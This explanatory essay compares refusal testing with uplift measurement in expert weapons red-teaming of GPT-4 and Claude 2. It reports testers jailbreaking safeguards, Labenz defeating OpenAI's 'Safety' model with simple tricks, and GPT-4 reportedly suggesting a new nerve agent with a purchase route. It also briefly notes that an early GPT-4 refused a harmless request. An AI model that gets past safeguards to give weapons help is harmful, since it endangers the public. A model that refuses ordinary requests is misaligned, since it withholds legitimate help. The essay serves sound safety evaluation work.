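# Expert weapons testing of GPT-4 and Claude 2: from content rules to measured uplift

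## How does testing for rule-breaking answers differ from measuring help with a weapon?

In 2022 and 2023, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, brought in chemists, biosecurity specialists and non-proliferation experts to test whether their chatbots would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from vast amounts of it and that their makers then tune to answer requests. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 2 that July. Were the companies enforcing content rules or measuring danger when they first hired these experts?

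Testing for rule-breaking answers is easy to confuse with measuring help with a weapon, because both involve typing alarming questions into a chatbot and reading the replies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reported the two close together, saying that the testers had drawn a variety of harmful responses out of GPT-4 and had explored whether it could give proliferators information they need. A harmful response shows that a rule has failed, but finding out whether anybody could do more with that response than without it takes a different kind of test.

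### Counting forbidden answers

A technology company's trust and safety department writes the rules on acceptable use and enforces them. For a language model the rules include a content policy, a list of the kinds of output that the model must not produce. Refusal testing checks the model against that list. The tester writes prompts that ask for forbidden things, runs them all, and counts how often the model complies:

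*violation rate = forbidden answers ÷ prompts tried*

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, describes tests of this type. OpenAI gave the model prompts meant to elicit hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human readers to identify the unwanted answers. It ran these tests to compare successive versions of the model quickly during training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

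Such a number is useful because it is easy to measure, anyone with the prompts can repeat the test on the next version, and a thousand prompts make it fairly precise. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that refusal rates feed directly into model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour. Readers also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score a perfect zero. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so running each prompt only once can miss what a persistent user would get.

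The larger gap is that the failure rate doesn't measure whether the forbidden answers are any good. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) illustrates this by scoring a model's answers to 520 harmful requests separately for refusal and for how specific and usable the harmful content was. In one condition, the model refused 315 requests, leaving 205 answers, or 39 per cent, that were not refusals. Only 23.5 per cent of the 520 answers passed the looser of two thresholds for actionable detail, and only 4 per cent passed the stricter one. The failure rate for the same answers is therefore 39, 23.5 or 4 per cent, depending on what counts as a failure. Even the 4 per cent figure comes from a language model grading text against a rubric, and nobody tried to use the answers for anything.

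### Measuring what a person gains

Uplift means how much more a person can achieve, or how much faster, with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. For a task that people either complete or fail, the definition is a subtraction:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with baseline tools*

The baseline is what the person could do without the model, usually with only the internet. Some studies report the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Others report how much less time the task takes with the model than with baseline tools.

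Uplift can look quite different as a ratio than as a difference. A rise from 1 to 4 per cent is fourfold but adds only three percentage points, while a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is twofold but adds forty. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies from 2023 to 2026, with results such as 2.53 times and 4.16 times the baseline, but a reader can't work out from either multiple alone how well anyone did.

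Organisations in the field also disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties the term to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, without any human participants. The guidelines propose a template for uplift claims that names the population, the task, the kind of access, what the comparison group had instead, and the size of the change with its margin of error. A claim that doesn't fit this template usually goes beyond its evidence.

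An uplift trial measures how much help a model gives with a weapon. Some participants get the model, others get only the baseline tools, and the researchers compare the results. The design is demanding, and a test that leaves out any part of it no longer measures uplift.

Measuring how much a model helps requires a comparison group that works without it. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a US Senate forum that his firm's testing for Anthropic could not by itself show that the model's knowledge was enabling on its own, or that a language model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. The baseline also shifts over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that people in the control group can go home and consult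 a commercial chatbot. Both would tend to shrink the measured difference. Baselines differ between users too. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, although a modest gain could matter more in their hands than a large one in a lone amateur's. A single uplift figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who used it.

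The trial needs participants because what a model delivers depends partly on the person using it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports one such trial, argues that people tailor their prompts, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, none of which happens when a tester feeds in a fixed list of questions. People can also get less from the model because they overlook good answers or never ask the right question, and some participants who had access to GPT-4 in that trial did not use it.

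They also need a scored task, with answers marked for success rather than for how impressive they sound. OpenAI's graders gave no marks for later steps to a participant who had missed a preliminary one, since an early failure would stop everything after it. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* shows why such strictness matters. It describes a study where novices with the model did somewhat better than those without, but the best of their plans still contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. A task can also be too easy. In a small laboratory trial described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to improve their results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting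 with an explicit risk model, which states who might do what harm and by what route, and basing the definition of uplift on it.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, which includes removing its refusals for the test. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. OpenAI therefore trained its participants to use the model and gave the vetted experts a research version that answered without refusing. The students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of their time trying to get past its safeguards. A refusal counts as a success in refusal testing, but in a trial of the most a model can help, it hides what the trial is meant to measure.

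### Two invented models

Suppose a company has two models and puts both through both tests. The numbers below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers | 20 of 1,000 prompts (2%) | 200 of 1,000 prompts (20%) |
| People who complete the task with the model | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| People who complete it with baseline tools | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
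| Uplift as a difference | 15 percentage points | 0 |
| Uplift as a ratio | 2 | 1 |

Model A is more dangerous than Model B when measured by uplift, since it doubles the number of people who succeed while Model B helps no one. Yet Model A looks ten times safer when the two are compared by violation rate.

A model can give useful help by answering questions that no rule forbids. Much of the work in reaching a difficult technical result is ordinary planning and troubleshooting, and a model that is good at those can help without writing a sentence that a policy would catch. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) similarly notes that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, and that a single harmful-sounding output is not enough. A test that scores each answer separately will not detect such a combination.

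Model B's 200 forbidden answers may be wrong. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's answers about weapons were often too vague, impractical, or prone to factual errors that could delay an attacker. A sufficiently persuasive wrong answer could even make uplift negative. Or the answers may be correct but easy to find online. While preparing its trial, OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to reach online than its staff had realised. A model that repeats such material breaks the policy but adds little to what a search would have found.

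The uplift trial would be less precise than the example suggests. With 40 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Model A's fifteen-point uplift runs from roughly minus 3 to plus 33 points, so chance could account for the whole effect. The violation rates, each based on 1,000 prompts, have a margin of error of two or three points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 15 to 30 per cent, the company would need about 120 people in each group at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, and about 200 at the 0.5 per cent level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but OpenAI worries about missing a real effect, which may do far more harm when the risk is a biological attack. Uplift is the measure that bears on danger, but measuring it is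 slower, more expensive and less precise than measuring rule violations. That may be part of why OpenAI could publish violation rates with GPT-4 in March 2023 but published its uplift trial only in January 2024.

### What the model knows, what it will say, and what difference it makes

Testers can examine what a model knows, what it will say with its safeguards on, and what difference it makes to a person. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, names a test for each. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the upper limit of what a model can do before its maker adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation, which includes refusal testing, looks at what still gets through afterwards. An uplift study compares people with and without the model. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, similarly distinguishes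 between expert assessment of capability, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies. Many researchers also use the term "dangerous capability evaluation" for a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful, whether or not it would normally refuse.

The results of one kind of test only loosely constrain the results of another. A model with no relevant knowledge can hardly give much uplift, so a poor result on a capability test is reassuring. A strong result is less conclusive, because the model's knowledge may be no better than what a search engine turns up, or the safeguards may keep it from the user. Uplift measured with the refusals removed is closer to an upper limit on what a member of the public could get than to an estimate of it. How far the public's uplift falls below that limit depends on how well the refusals hold.

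Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its makers can fix the flaws. Domain-expert red teaming gives this job to people with professional knowledge of the harm, such as chemists or virologists, because they can tell whether an answer is correct. A content moderator can see that a recipe breaks a rule, but not whether it would work. The method therefore mainly tests what the model knows and, when safeguards are in place, what it will say. OpenAI's experts tested versions of GPT-4 with and without the later safety measures, while Anthropic's used an interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement.

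Expert testers find it harder to judge how much a model helps a person than whether an answer breaks a rule. Someone who knows the literature can make a useful, informed guess about whether an answer improves on a library, but it is still an expert's guess about what a novice could do. In a companion brief on biology, the Frontier Model Forum lists the GPT-4 System Card under red-team evaluations and reserves the controlled study label for work such as OpenAI's later trial.

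This kind of expert testing went beyond checking rules but did not measure uplift, so its origin can be explained in more than one way. It may have been an extension of ordinary trust-and-safety work, as models became able to discuss weapons in detail and the companies added weapons to the list of things to check. It may have come from staff who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted early measurements of dangerous abilities. Or scientists, governments and the public may have pressed the companies to do it.

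## What did the outside experts do with GPT-4, and what did they find?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, seven months before the public could use the model. More than 50 people took part, according to OpenAI's system card. They came from chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, fairness research, disinformation, trust and safety, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education, healthcare and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Weapons were one subject among many, and the card does not give the number of people who worked on them.

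The card thanks 41 testers by name without listing their specialities. Murgia (2023) interviewed 14 of them for *OpenAI's red team*, a report for the Financial Times. One had looked for religious and gender bias in English and Farsi, another had tested how well the model could help with crimes, and a third was an English teacher interested in lost learning. The interviewees included one chemist, Andrew White of the University of Rochester, but Murgia describes none of them as a specialist in biological or nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that other testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but none of the testers it contacted would give details of specific tests. The public evidence on the weapons work therefore consists of a short section of the system card and the recollections of a few people, mainly White and the security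 researcher Lauren Kahn.

Murgia reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours with the model over several months, and that most of her interviewees earned about $100 an hour. At those rates, 50 people would have worked a total of 500 to 2,000 hours and cost $50,000 to $200,000, for every subject from hate speech to nuclear weapons. The 10-to-40-hour range can't hold for everyone, since one of her interviewees, Nathan Labenz, has said elsewhere that he dropped all other work for two months to test GPT-4.

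OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, had the experts probe them, and adjusted the plan as results came in, running new rounds of testing as it added safeguards. It acknowledges that its choice of experts influenced how they probed the model and what they saw as a risk, because most had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI's technical report credits Lama Ahmad with leading the expert programme and Sarah Shoker, a research scientist at the company, with the testing on non-proliferation and national security. Shoker's contributor profile on Lawfare lists her as leader of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, and she is the first author of *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on steps that rivals can take to lower the risk of conflict.

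### Which GPT-4 they tested

The outside experts tested versions of GPT-4 that the public never used. OpenAI gave them GPT-4-early, which it had tuned to follow instructions but which had minimal safety measures. It also gave them some forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the version it prepared for release, while their safeguards were still under development. OpenAI tested GPT-4-launch internally on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

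Both versions were built on the base model, GPT-4 before any tuning. OpenAI left the base model out of the card's comparisons because the domain experts had found it hard to use effectively. The card does not explain why, but the way such models work suggests a reason. A base model continues the text it is given, so it might follow a chemistry question with four more questions, as on an exam paper, or with a digression like those on internet forums. Getting a useful answer takes practice with language models, which experts in chemistry or arms control may not have had.

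The experts probably missed little of the model's knowledge by testing tuned versions instead of the base model. OpenAI found that the base and tuned models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from its original training. That ability had grown since GPT-3.5, which scored between the 22nd and 46th percentiles on AP Chemistry, an American exam for secondary-school students taking college-level courses. GPT-4 scored between the 71st and 88th. But multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to long technical answers, which tuning may have changed.

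GPT-4-early may also have refused some requests. OpenAI describes it as overcautious in certain ways, and the technical report includes an example of an early version refusing to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. Labenz, however, recalls that the first version he received, which he identifies as GPT-4-early, was willing to do anything. Perhaps the name covers several snapshots of the model. The difference matters for the weapons tests because the card does not record which version produced which finding.

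### What the system card reports about weapons

The testers explored whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI calls such people proliferators, using NATO's definition of proliferation, which includes both states and other groups. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

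GPT-4 did well at finding and explaining public information. It could describe common routes to a weapon, including successful historical attempts. It could suggest vulnerable targets, outline the usual security around sensitive materials and name the basic components of a radiological device. In biology and chemistry, it could rework some compounds already described online, including harmful ones, and identify mutations that affect a pathogen's ability to cause disease. The testers also got useful information about renting facilities, equipment and suppliers, including companies more likely to break American export rules.

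GPT-4 also gave feedback on testers' plans for acquiring what they needed, which they thought could help an attacker. Of the abilities on the card's list, this is the least like using a search engine, which can find a supplier's page but can't point out a weak step in someone's plan. A comparison of how long people take to look up facts would miss any advantage from such feedback.

According to OpenAI's card, GPT-4's longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and its instructions for tasks with many steps tended to be vague or wrong. It also repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity, and the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. It was therefore better at early research into what is known than at guiding someone through the work, where a single error can ruin the later steps.

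According to the GPT-4 system card, the information was most likely to be useful to individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training. This is plausible, since trained scientists already know how to find and read the literature. But untrained people are also the least able to recognise mistakes, and the testers found that GPT-4's wrong answers often looked persuasive. The card doesn't describe any test of whether novices could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

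OpenAI cautioned that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that export controls and licences make hard to obtain. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he was glad OpenAI had made this point. He said GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps from acquiring materials to developing, improving and distributing a weapon. John Burden, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for an attacker, but was more worried that the model could shorten the time research takes. Neither had taken part in the testing, and both were judging the summary that OpenAI chose to publish.

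### The comparison with search engines

In the card's most concrete weapons result, the testers chose a set of questions, put them to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and finished their research sooner with GPT-4. In some cases they saved several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded from this that a key risk was GPT-4's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could understand.

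OpenAI published almost nothing that would let a reader check the result. The card does not give the number of questions or testers, the scoring method, or the raw times. Saving several hours could mean cutting most of a day's work or a small part of a week's, and "some cases" could mean two questions out of five or two out of fifty. OpenAI also did not report whether GPT-4 was ever slower, how the testers decided that research was complete, or who checked the answers for accuracy.

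The card omits details of the procedure that could affect whether GPT-4 appeared to save time, as well as how much. It does not give the order in which the testers used the two tools. If one person researched the same question with both, the second search would have gone faster because that person already knew part of the answer. The testers also chose their own questions, perhaps after many hours of finding out what GPT-4 was good at. Finally, the testers were experts, but the card's conclusion is about people who are not. An expert knows the right search terms and can quickly discard a bad page. A novice, who can do neither, might save more time with GPT-4 than the testers did, or might lose time chasing errors that the testers would have caught.

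Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that no rigorous testing had compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. This seems to contradict the card, but the remark comes in the middle of an interview with Kahn and may apply only to her part of the work. The OpenAI researchers who had run the proliferation tests were not available to comment. If the remark applies to the whole programme, the simplest way to reconcile it with the card is that the testers made only an informal comparison.

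Shoker explained the card's lack of detail in a Twitter post that the Bulletin quoted. She wrote that the aim was to balance "informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". That explains why the weapons section prints only one question and answer, in which GPT-4-launch names a public scientific database, but it is a weaker explanation for the missing counts and times. OpenAI could have published the number of questions and the median time saved without helping an attacker, and readers could then have told whether the testers had found a regular effect or a few striking cases. The search comparison is still the closest the GPT-4 testers came to measuring the model against a baseline.

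### Andrew White's chemistry test

In the card's section on how GPT-4 interacts with other systems, OpenAI describes a chemistry test in which one tester connected GPT-4 to other software. The task was to find compounds with properties similar to a given one and buy one of them. The software could search scientific papers and the web, look up molecules, propose changes to a compound and check whether a supplier sold the result. GPT-4 chose which tool to use at each step, based on the earlier results.

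The published example started from a leukaemia drug, so nothing in it was dangerous. GPT-4 found alternatives that were for sale, and OpenAI warned that someone could repeat the process to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The card does not report that the tester did this.

The tester also tried to buy the compound. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the compound still reached the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew the customer was a university researcher or had made a mistake, and it called for checks with other suppliers and in other countries. One order by one academic is weak evidence of whether suppliers would stop a suspicious order, but it does show that a purchase involves people and procedures outside the model.

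OpenAI does not name the tester, but the description fits White, who appears in the card's acknowledgements. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) describes him as a chemical engineer whom OpenAI paid to try to make the model "do something bad". He told Murgia that he gave GPT-4 scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers through what the report calls plug-ins. He presumably added these himself, since OpenAI launched its plug-in feature only around the time of GPT-4's release. He expected GPT-4 to help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but he also saw a significant risk that people would use it for dangerous chemistry.

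Murgia's article opens with a much more alarming result. She reported that White had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, and that the chatbot had then found a place to make it. Yet OpenAI wrote in the system card that the testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. If both statements are accurate, they must refer to different tests or different achievements.

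The added tools could explain the difference, because a model that could not design a new substance by itself might well produce one with help from other software. The card's weapons section mentions combining GPT-4 with other software as a further risk, which suggests that GPT-4 was working alone when it failed to produce new substances. In the leukaemia test, separate software proposed the chemical modifications, and GPT-4 decided when to use it and what to do with the results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credited the chain of connected systems with producing new compounds.

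However, the newspaper report does not confirm this explanation. It says that White used GPT-4 to suggest a compound and that he used plug-ins, but it does not make clear whether the plug-ins contributed to the suggestion or only to the later search for a manufacturer. If they contributed only to the search, GPT-4 would have proposed the compound unaided, and the conflict with the card would remain.

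The two accounts may also use their words differently. Suggesting a compound is easier than engineering one, which could mean working out that it would be stable, could be made and would have the intended effect. Murgia does not report that anyone made the compound or that another chemist assessed it. "New" could mean different things too. Under the instructions for the leukaemia test, a compound counted as novel if nobody had patented it, but the weapons testers may have wanted something less similar to known compounds. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant "biochemical substances" to include nerve agents, or whether White belonged to the group whose failure the card reports.

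The tools are the most likely single explanation, but the published evidence is not enough to be certain. That would require the prompts, the answers and a chemist's judgement of the proposed compound, all of which OpenAI had good reason to withhold. White's report should therefore count as evidence that GPT-4, perhaps with help, could name a candidate that an expert took seriously, but not that it could design a working weapon.

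### Why Lauren Kahn was not alarmed

Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, studied how AI might raise or lower the risk of unintended conflict between countries. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she had spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4, mostly in a version she called "non-safety", to find the upper limits of what it knew about specialised security topics. She was looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than, for example, Google.

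She found the procedural detail in the answers a little new, but GPT-4 seemed to her to be just another tool for malicious people who already existed. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said, though she acknowledged that she might not be malicious enough. She doubted that GPT-4 by itself would dramatically help individuals get around export controls or reach privileged knowledge, but she thought connecting it to other systems could change that.

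Kahn told Murgia that when she looked into how someone might use GPT-4 in a cyberattack on military systems, she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" that she could refine further. The two interviews are compatible, because an answer can be more detailed than a tester expected without giving an attacker a large advantage. Kahn and other security testers also found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing.

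The Bulletin introduced her as one of the researchers with expertise in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, but the tests she described to it were about disinformation, hacking and corrupting the data that military systems depend on. Her reassurance is useful on those subjects, but it doesn't override White's concern about chemistry, which is based on tests in his own field with tools she doesn't mention having. She regarded the exercise as exploratory and valued it mainly for bringing policy specialists and technologists together.

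### Nathan Labenz's criticism of the programme

Nathan Labenz is a co-founder of Waymark, which makes video advertisements with AI. Waymark was an OpenAI customer, and he first used GPT-4 through a customer preview, then asked to join the safety testing. He discussed the experience two weeks after GPT-4's release, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. In November 2023 he gave a far more critical account of how OpenAI had run the programme, which 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast, rebroadcast the following month.

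Labenz remembers that the red team was small and most of its members did little. They were accomplished in their own fields, but few showed that they knew how to get good results from a language model, which took more skill in 2022 than a year later. OpenAI's staff gave them little guidance. When one tester reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, Labenz was certain that the tester had prompted it badly, and he tried to show colleagues how to do better. For a time he wrote about half the posts in the team's shared channel. OpenAI also told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to score models, so he worked through some of the questions by hand.

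If the weapons specialists were as inexperienced with language models as Labenz says the testers generally were, some of the vague and impractical answers in the card may have come from poor elicitation. A more skilled user, or one with more than 10 to 40 hours, might have got better answers, in which case the card understates what GPT-4 could do. OpenAI's own remark that domain experts struggled with the base model lends this some support.

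It is unclear how far the criticism applies to the weapons testing. Labenz tested the model broadly, judged the other testers by what they posted, and did not describe the weapons work. Shoker's testers may have had more guidance than he saw. The rule against benchmarks is consistent with the card's lack of numbers on weapons, but someone may still have timed the comparison with search engines.

Labenz was more troubled by the safeguards. He saw three or four versions of the model in two months, and OpenAI expected one of them, called "Safety", to refuse every unsafe category of request. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that simple tricks defeated it within minutes and that OpenAI's staff could not reproduce his results at first. They would not tell him what safety conditions the model had to meet before release, or whether there were any. He consulted a few friends in the field and then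 a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. OpenAI then ended his participation because he had talked to people outside the programme.

In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a less capable model than GPT-4. People still found ways around its safeguards, but doing so took some effort. Labenz wrote to OpenAI that this had considerably improved his opinion of the company, and its staff acknowledged that they would do some things differently in future. He came to see his two months of testing as an early part of a more serious effort. But he complained that a fraud prompt he had submitted as a tester still worked on the GPT-4 versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023.

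Many of the testers whom Murgia interviewed thought that OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously before the launch. Timing may explain part of their disagreement with Labenz, who left while the safeguards were at their weakest, whereas others saw them improve. He was also recalling events from about a year earlier, and OpenAI had removed him from the programme. But testers could fairly call the assessment rigorous because the model became safer and still know nothing about how carefully the weapons specialists had worked. OpenAI did at least enlarge the testing effort later, as Labenz had urged. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

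## What did biosecurity experts do with Anthropic's models around Claude 2?

Anthropic began with biology alone, while OpenAI spread its GPT-4 testers over more than a dozen fields. Anthropic treated the biology project as a trial run for a method it could later apply to other national-security risks. It called the method frontier threats red teaming, meaning long, expert-led testing of a model's most dangerous capabilities.

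Most of what the public knows about the project comes from a post Anthropic published on 26 July 2023 and a written statement Casagrande submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, did the testing, and Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Both accounts are first-hand, but neither is disinterested, because Anthropic sells the model and Gryphon sold the testing. Neither company published the questions, the answers or the scores. But they wrote for different readers more than four months apart, and their accounts mostly agree where they overlap.

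### Who did the work

Anthropic asked Gryphon to red-team its models. Gryphon had been working with language model developers since February 2023, using staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Anthropic's post describes more than 150 hours of testing with "top biosecurity experts" but does not name a firm, and Casagrande does not give the number of hours. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Anthropic hired Gryphon for this testing.

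The 150 hours equal nearly four weeks of full-time work for one person. Over the six months Anthropic gives for the project, they average about six hours a week, shared among an unknown number of experts. The GPT-4 testers probably worked more hours in total, but only part of that time went to biology, and the share is unknown.

Anthropic recommends that subject specialists and language-model specialists spend more than 100 hours working together on such a project, because the subject specialists may need to learn how to get good answers from a model. Nathan Labenz had complained that most of OpenAI's testers did not know how to do this.

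The experts used a private interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, so nobody would block their accounts for asking about weapons. The model was still trained to refuse some requests, since Anthropic writes that the experts learned to "jailbreak" it, or get answers it was trained to withhold. Their results therefore fall somewhere between the model's full knowledge and what an ordinary customer could get from it.

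### Which Claude they tested

Neither Anthropic nor Semafor specified the version. Anthropic wrote "our model" in its post and again in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement for the British government that mentions hiring a third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. Semafor wrote that Gryphon had evaluated "Claude" and other language models.

Gryphon's project ran from about February to July 2023, starting about five months before Anthropic released Claude 2, the successor to Claude 1.3, on 11 July. An early version of Claude 2 may already have existed when the project started, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. TIME reported that Anthropic created several versions of Claude 2 and then chose the one that best met its needs, so a tester who had "Claude 2" in the spring might not have had the model that the public later used.

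The experts also tested more than one model. Anthropic found that its models became more capable as they got larger, which required comparing models of different sizes. Casagrande describes tests on versions that imitated older models.

Anthropic's publicity for the launch doesn't establish whether biosecurity experts tested Claude 2. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) mentions "extensive red-teaming" and reports that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a set of harmful prompts, but it does not mention biology or national security. TIME's account of the tests before the release covers bias, lying and harmful content, but not biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that Claude 2 had launched "after extensive testing", but this remark is part of an introduction to the company's safety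 work in general. He describes the biology study two pages later and does not connect it to a particular model.

The safeguards are stronger evidence of a link to Claude 2. Amodei wrote that after discovering the biological risk, Anthropic had introduced protections in its "currently deployed AI system". In a post the next day, the company said they were in its "public-facing frontier model", which by then was Claude 2. Claude 2 therefore had these protections within 15 days of its release, but neither document makes clear whether it had them on the first day.

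These documents indicate that Gryphon tested Claude models in the months before Claude 2's release, possibly including early versions of Claude 2. They do not describe the project as the pre-release weapons test of Claude 2.

### From a threat model to a list of questions

Anthropic and the experts began with threat models, which are descriptions of how someone might cause harm. These covered which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be to be dangerous.

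OpenAI had started with a guess about the riskiest areas and let its experts explore. A threat model lets testers decide how to judge answers before they see them. A dull answer to a practical problem that most people can't solve would count for far more than a lurid paragraph about something any attacker could already manage. The requirement for accuracy and frequency also gives testers something to measure, but Anthropic did not publish the levels it chose, so readers can't tell how close the models came to them.

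Gryphon then wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge along the whole technical path to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to using it. This breadth matters because a model can be good at one stage and poor at another, as GPT-4 was, so questions about only the early stages would miss a later weakness.

A fixed list lets testers compare several models on identical questions, which is difficult after free conversations. But it covers only the routes its writers thought of, and testers who keep to it can't follow up on an unexpected answer as an attacker would. The experts questioned the model and also talked with it, so the project had some of the advantages of both approaches.

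Gryphon's staff were well qualified to mark the answers, but Casagrande does not report what counted as accurate, or whether two people marked the same answer independently. His finding that the models could answer "almost all" of the questions is stronger if every detail had to be right than if a broadly right answer was enough.

Anthropic later hired Gryphon again to study ways to misuse biology other than weapons. Gryphon held a series of workshops where more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed these misuses and the gaps in knowledge that currently prevent them. Their scenarios included damage to ecosystems and to the bioeconomy, interference with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the recovery of information redacted from sensitive documents. A rubric about one path to a weapon would have missed most of these. The aim was to train Anthropic's models not to help with them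 either.

### Why they asked each question at least ten times

Gryphon asked every question on its list at least ten times because a model's answers to the same question vary. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and they answered a few critical ones accurately nearly every time.

With ten attempts, a model can pass the test of answering correctly "at least sometimes" without being reliable. Suppose it gets a question right 20 per cent of the time. It is wrong on any one attempt with probability 0.8, so the chance of at least one correct answer in ten is:

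*1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent*

A tester who asked this question only once would probably conclude that the model didn't know the answer, even though asking ten times would probably show that it did. Asking repeatedly tells the tester more about the danger, because an attacker can also ask ten times.

A weapon takes many steps, though, and mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a plan has six steps, that each depends on one answer, and that the model gets each answer right 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six answers are right on a single attempt is:

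*0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26 per cent*

The same two calculations for other levels of accuracy give very different impressions of a model. These figures are illustrations, not Gryphon's results.

| Chance that one answer is right | Right at least once in ten attempts | All six steps right on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 74% |

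The middle column differs little between a model that is right half the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time, while the right column rises from 1.6 to 74 per cent. A modest improvement in each answer can make a large difference to a long plan, which is one reason the experts worried about the next generation of models even though the current one still made so many mistakes.

The user's knowledge matters as much as the model's accuracy. If someone asks the model that is right 20 per cent of the time all six questions, ten times each, there is about a 51 per cent chance that the 60 replies include a correct answer to every question. An expert could pick those answers out, but a novice who chose one reply at random for each question would get all six right about once in 15,600 tries.

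Real novices would do better than that. They could choose the most common answer, although this fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. They could also try an answer in practice and go back to the model if it didn't work, at least where failure is quick, inexpensive and easy to see. But novices with six correct answers might still be unable to carry them out. The calculation shows why a model can get nearly everything on the list right and still be a poor guide for someone who knows none of it.

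### Stand-ins for older models

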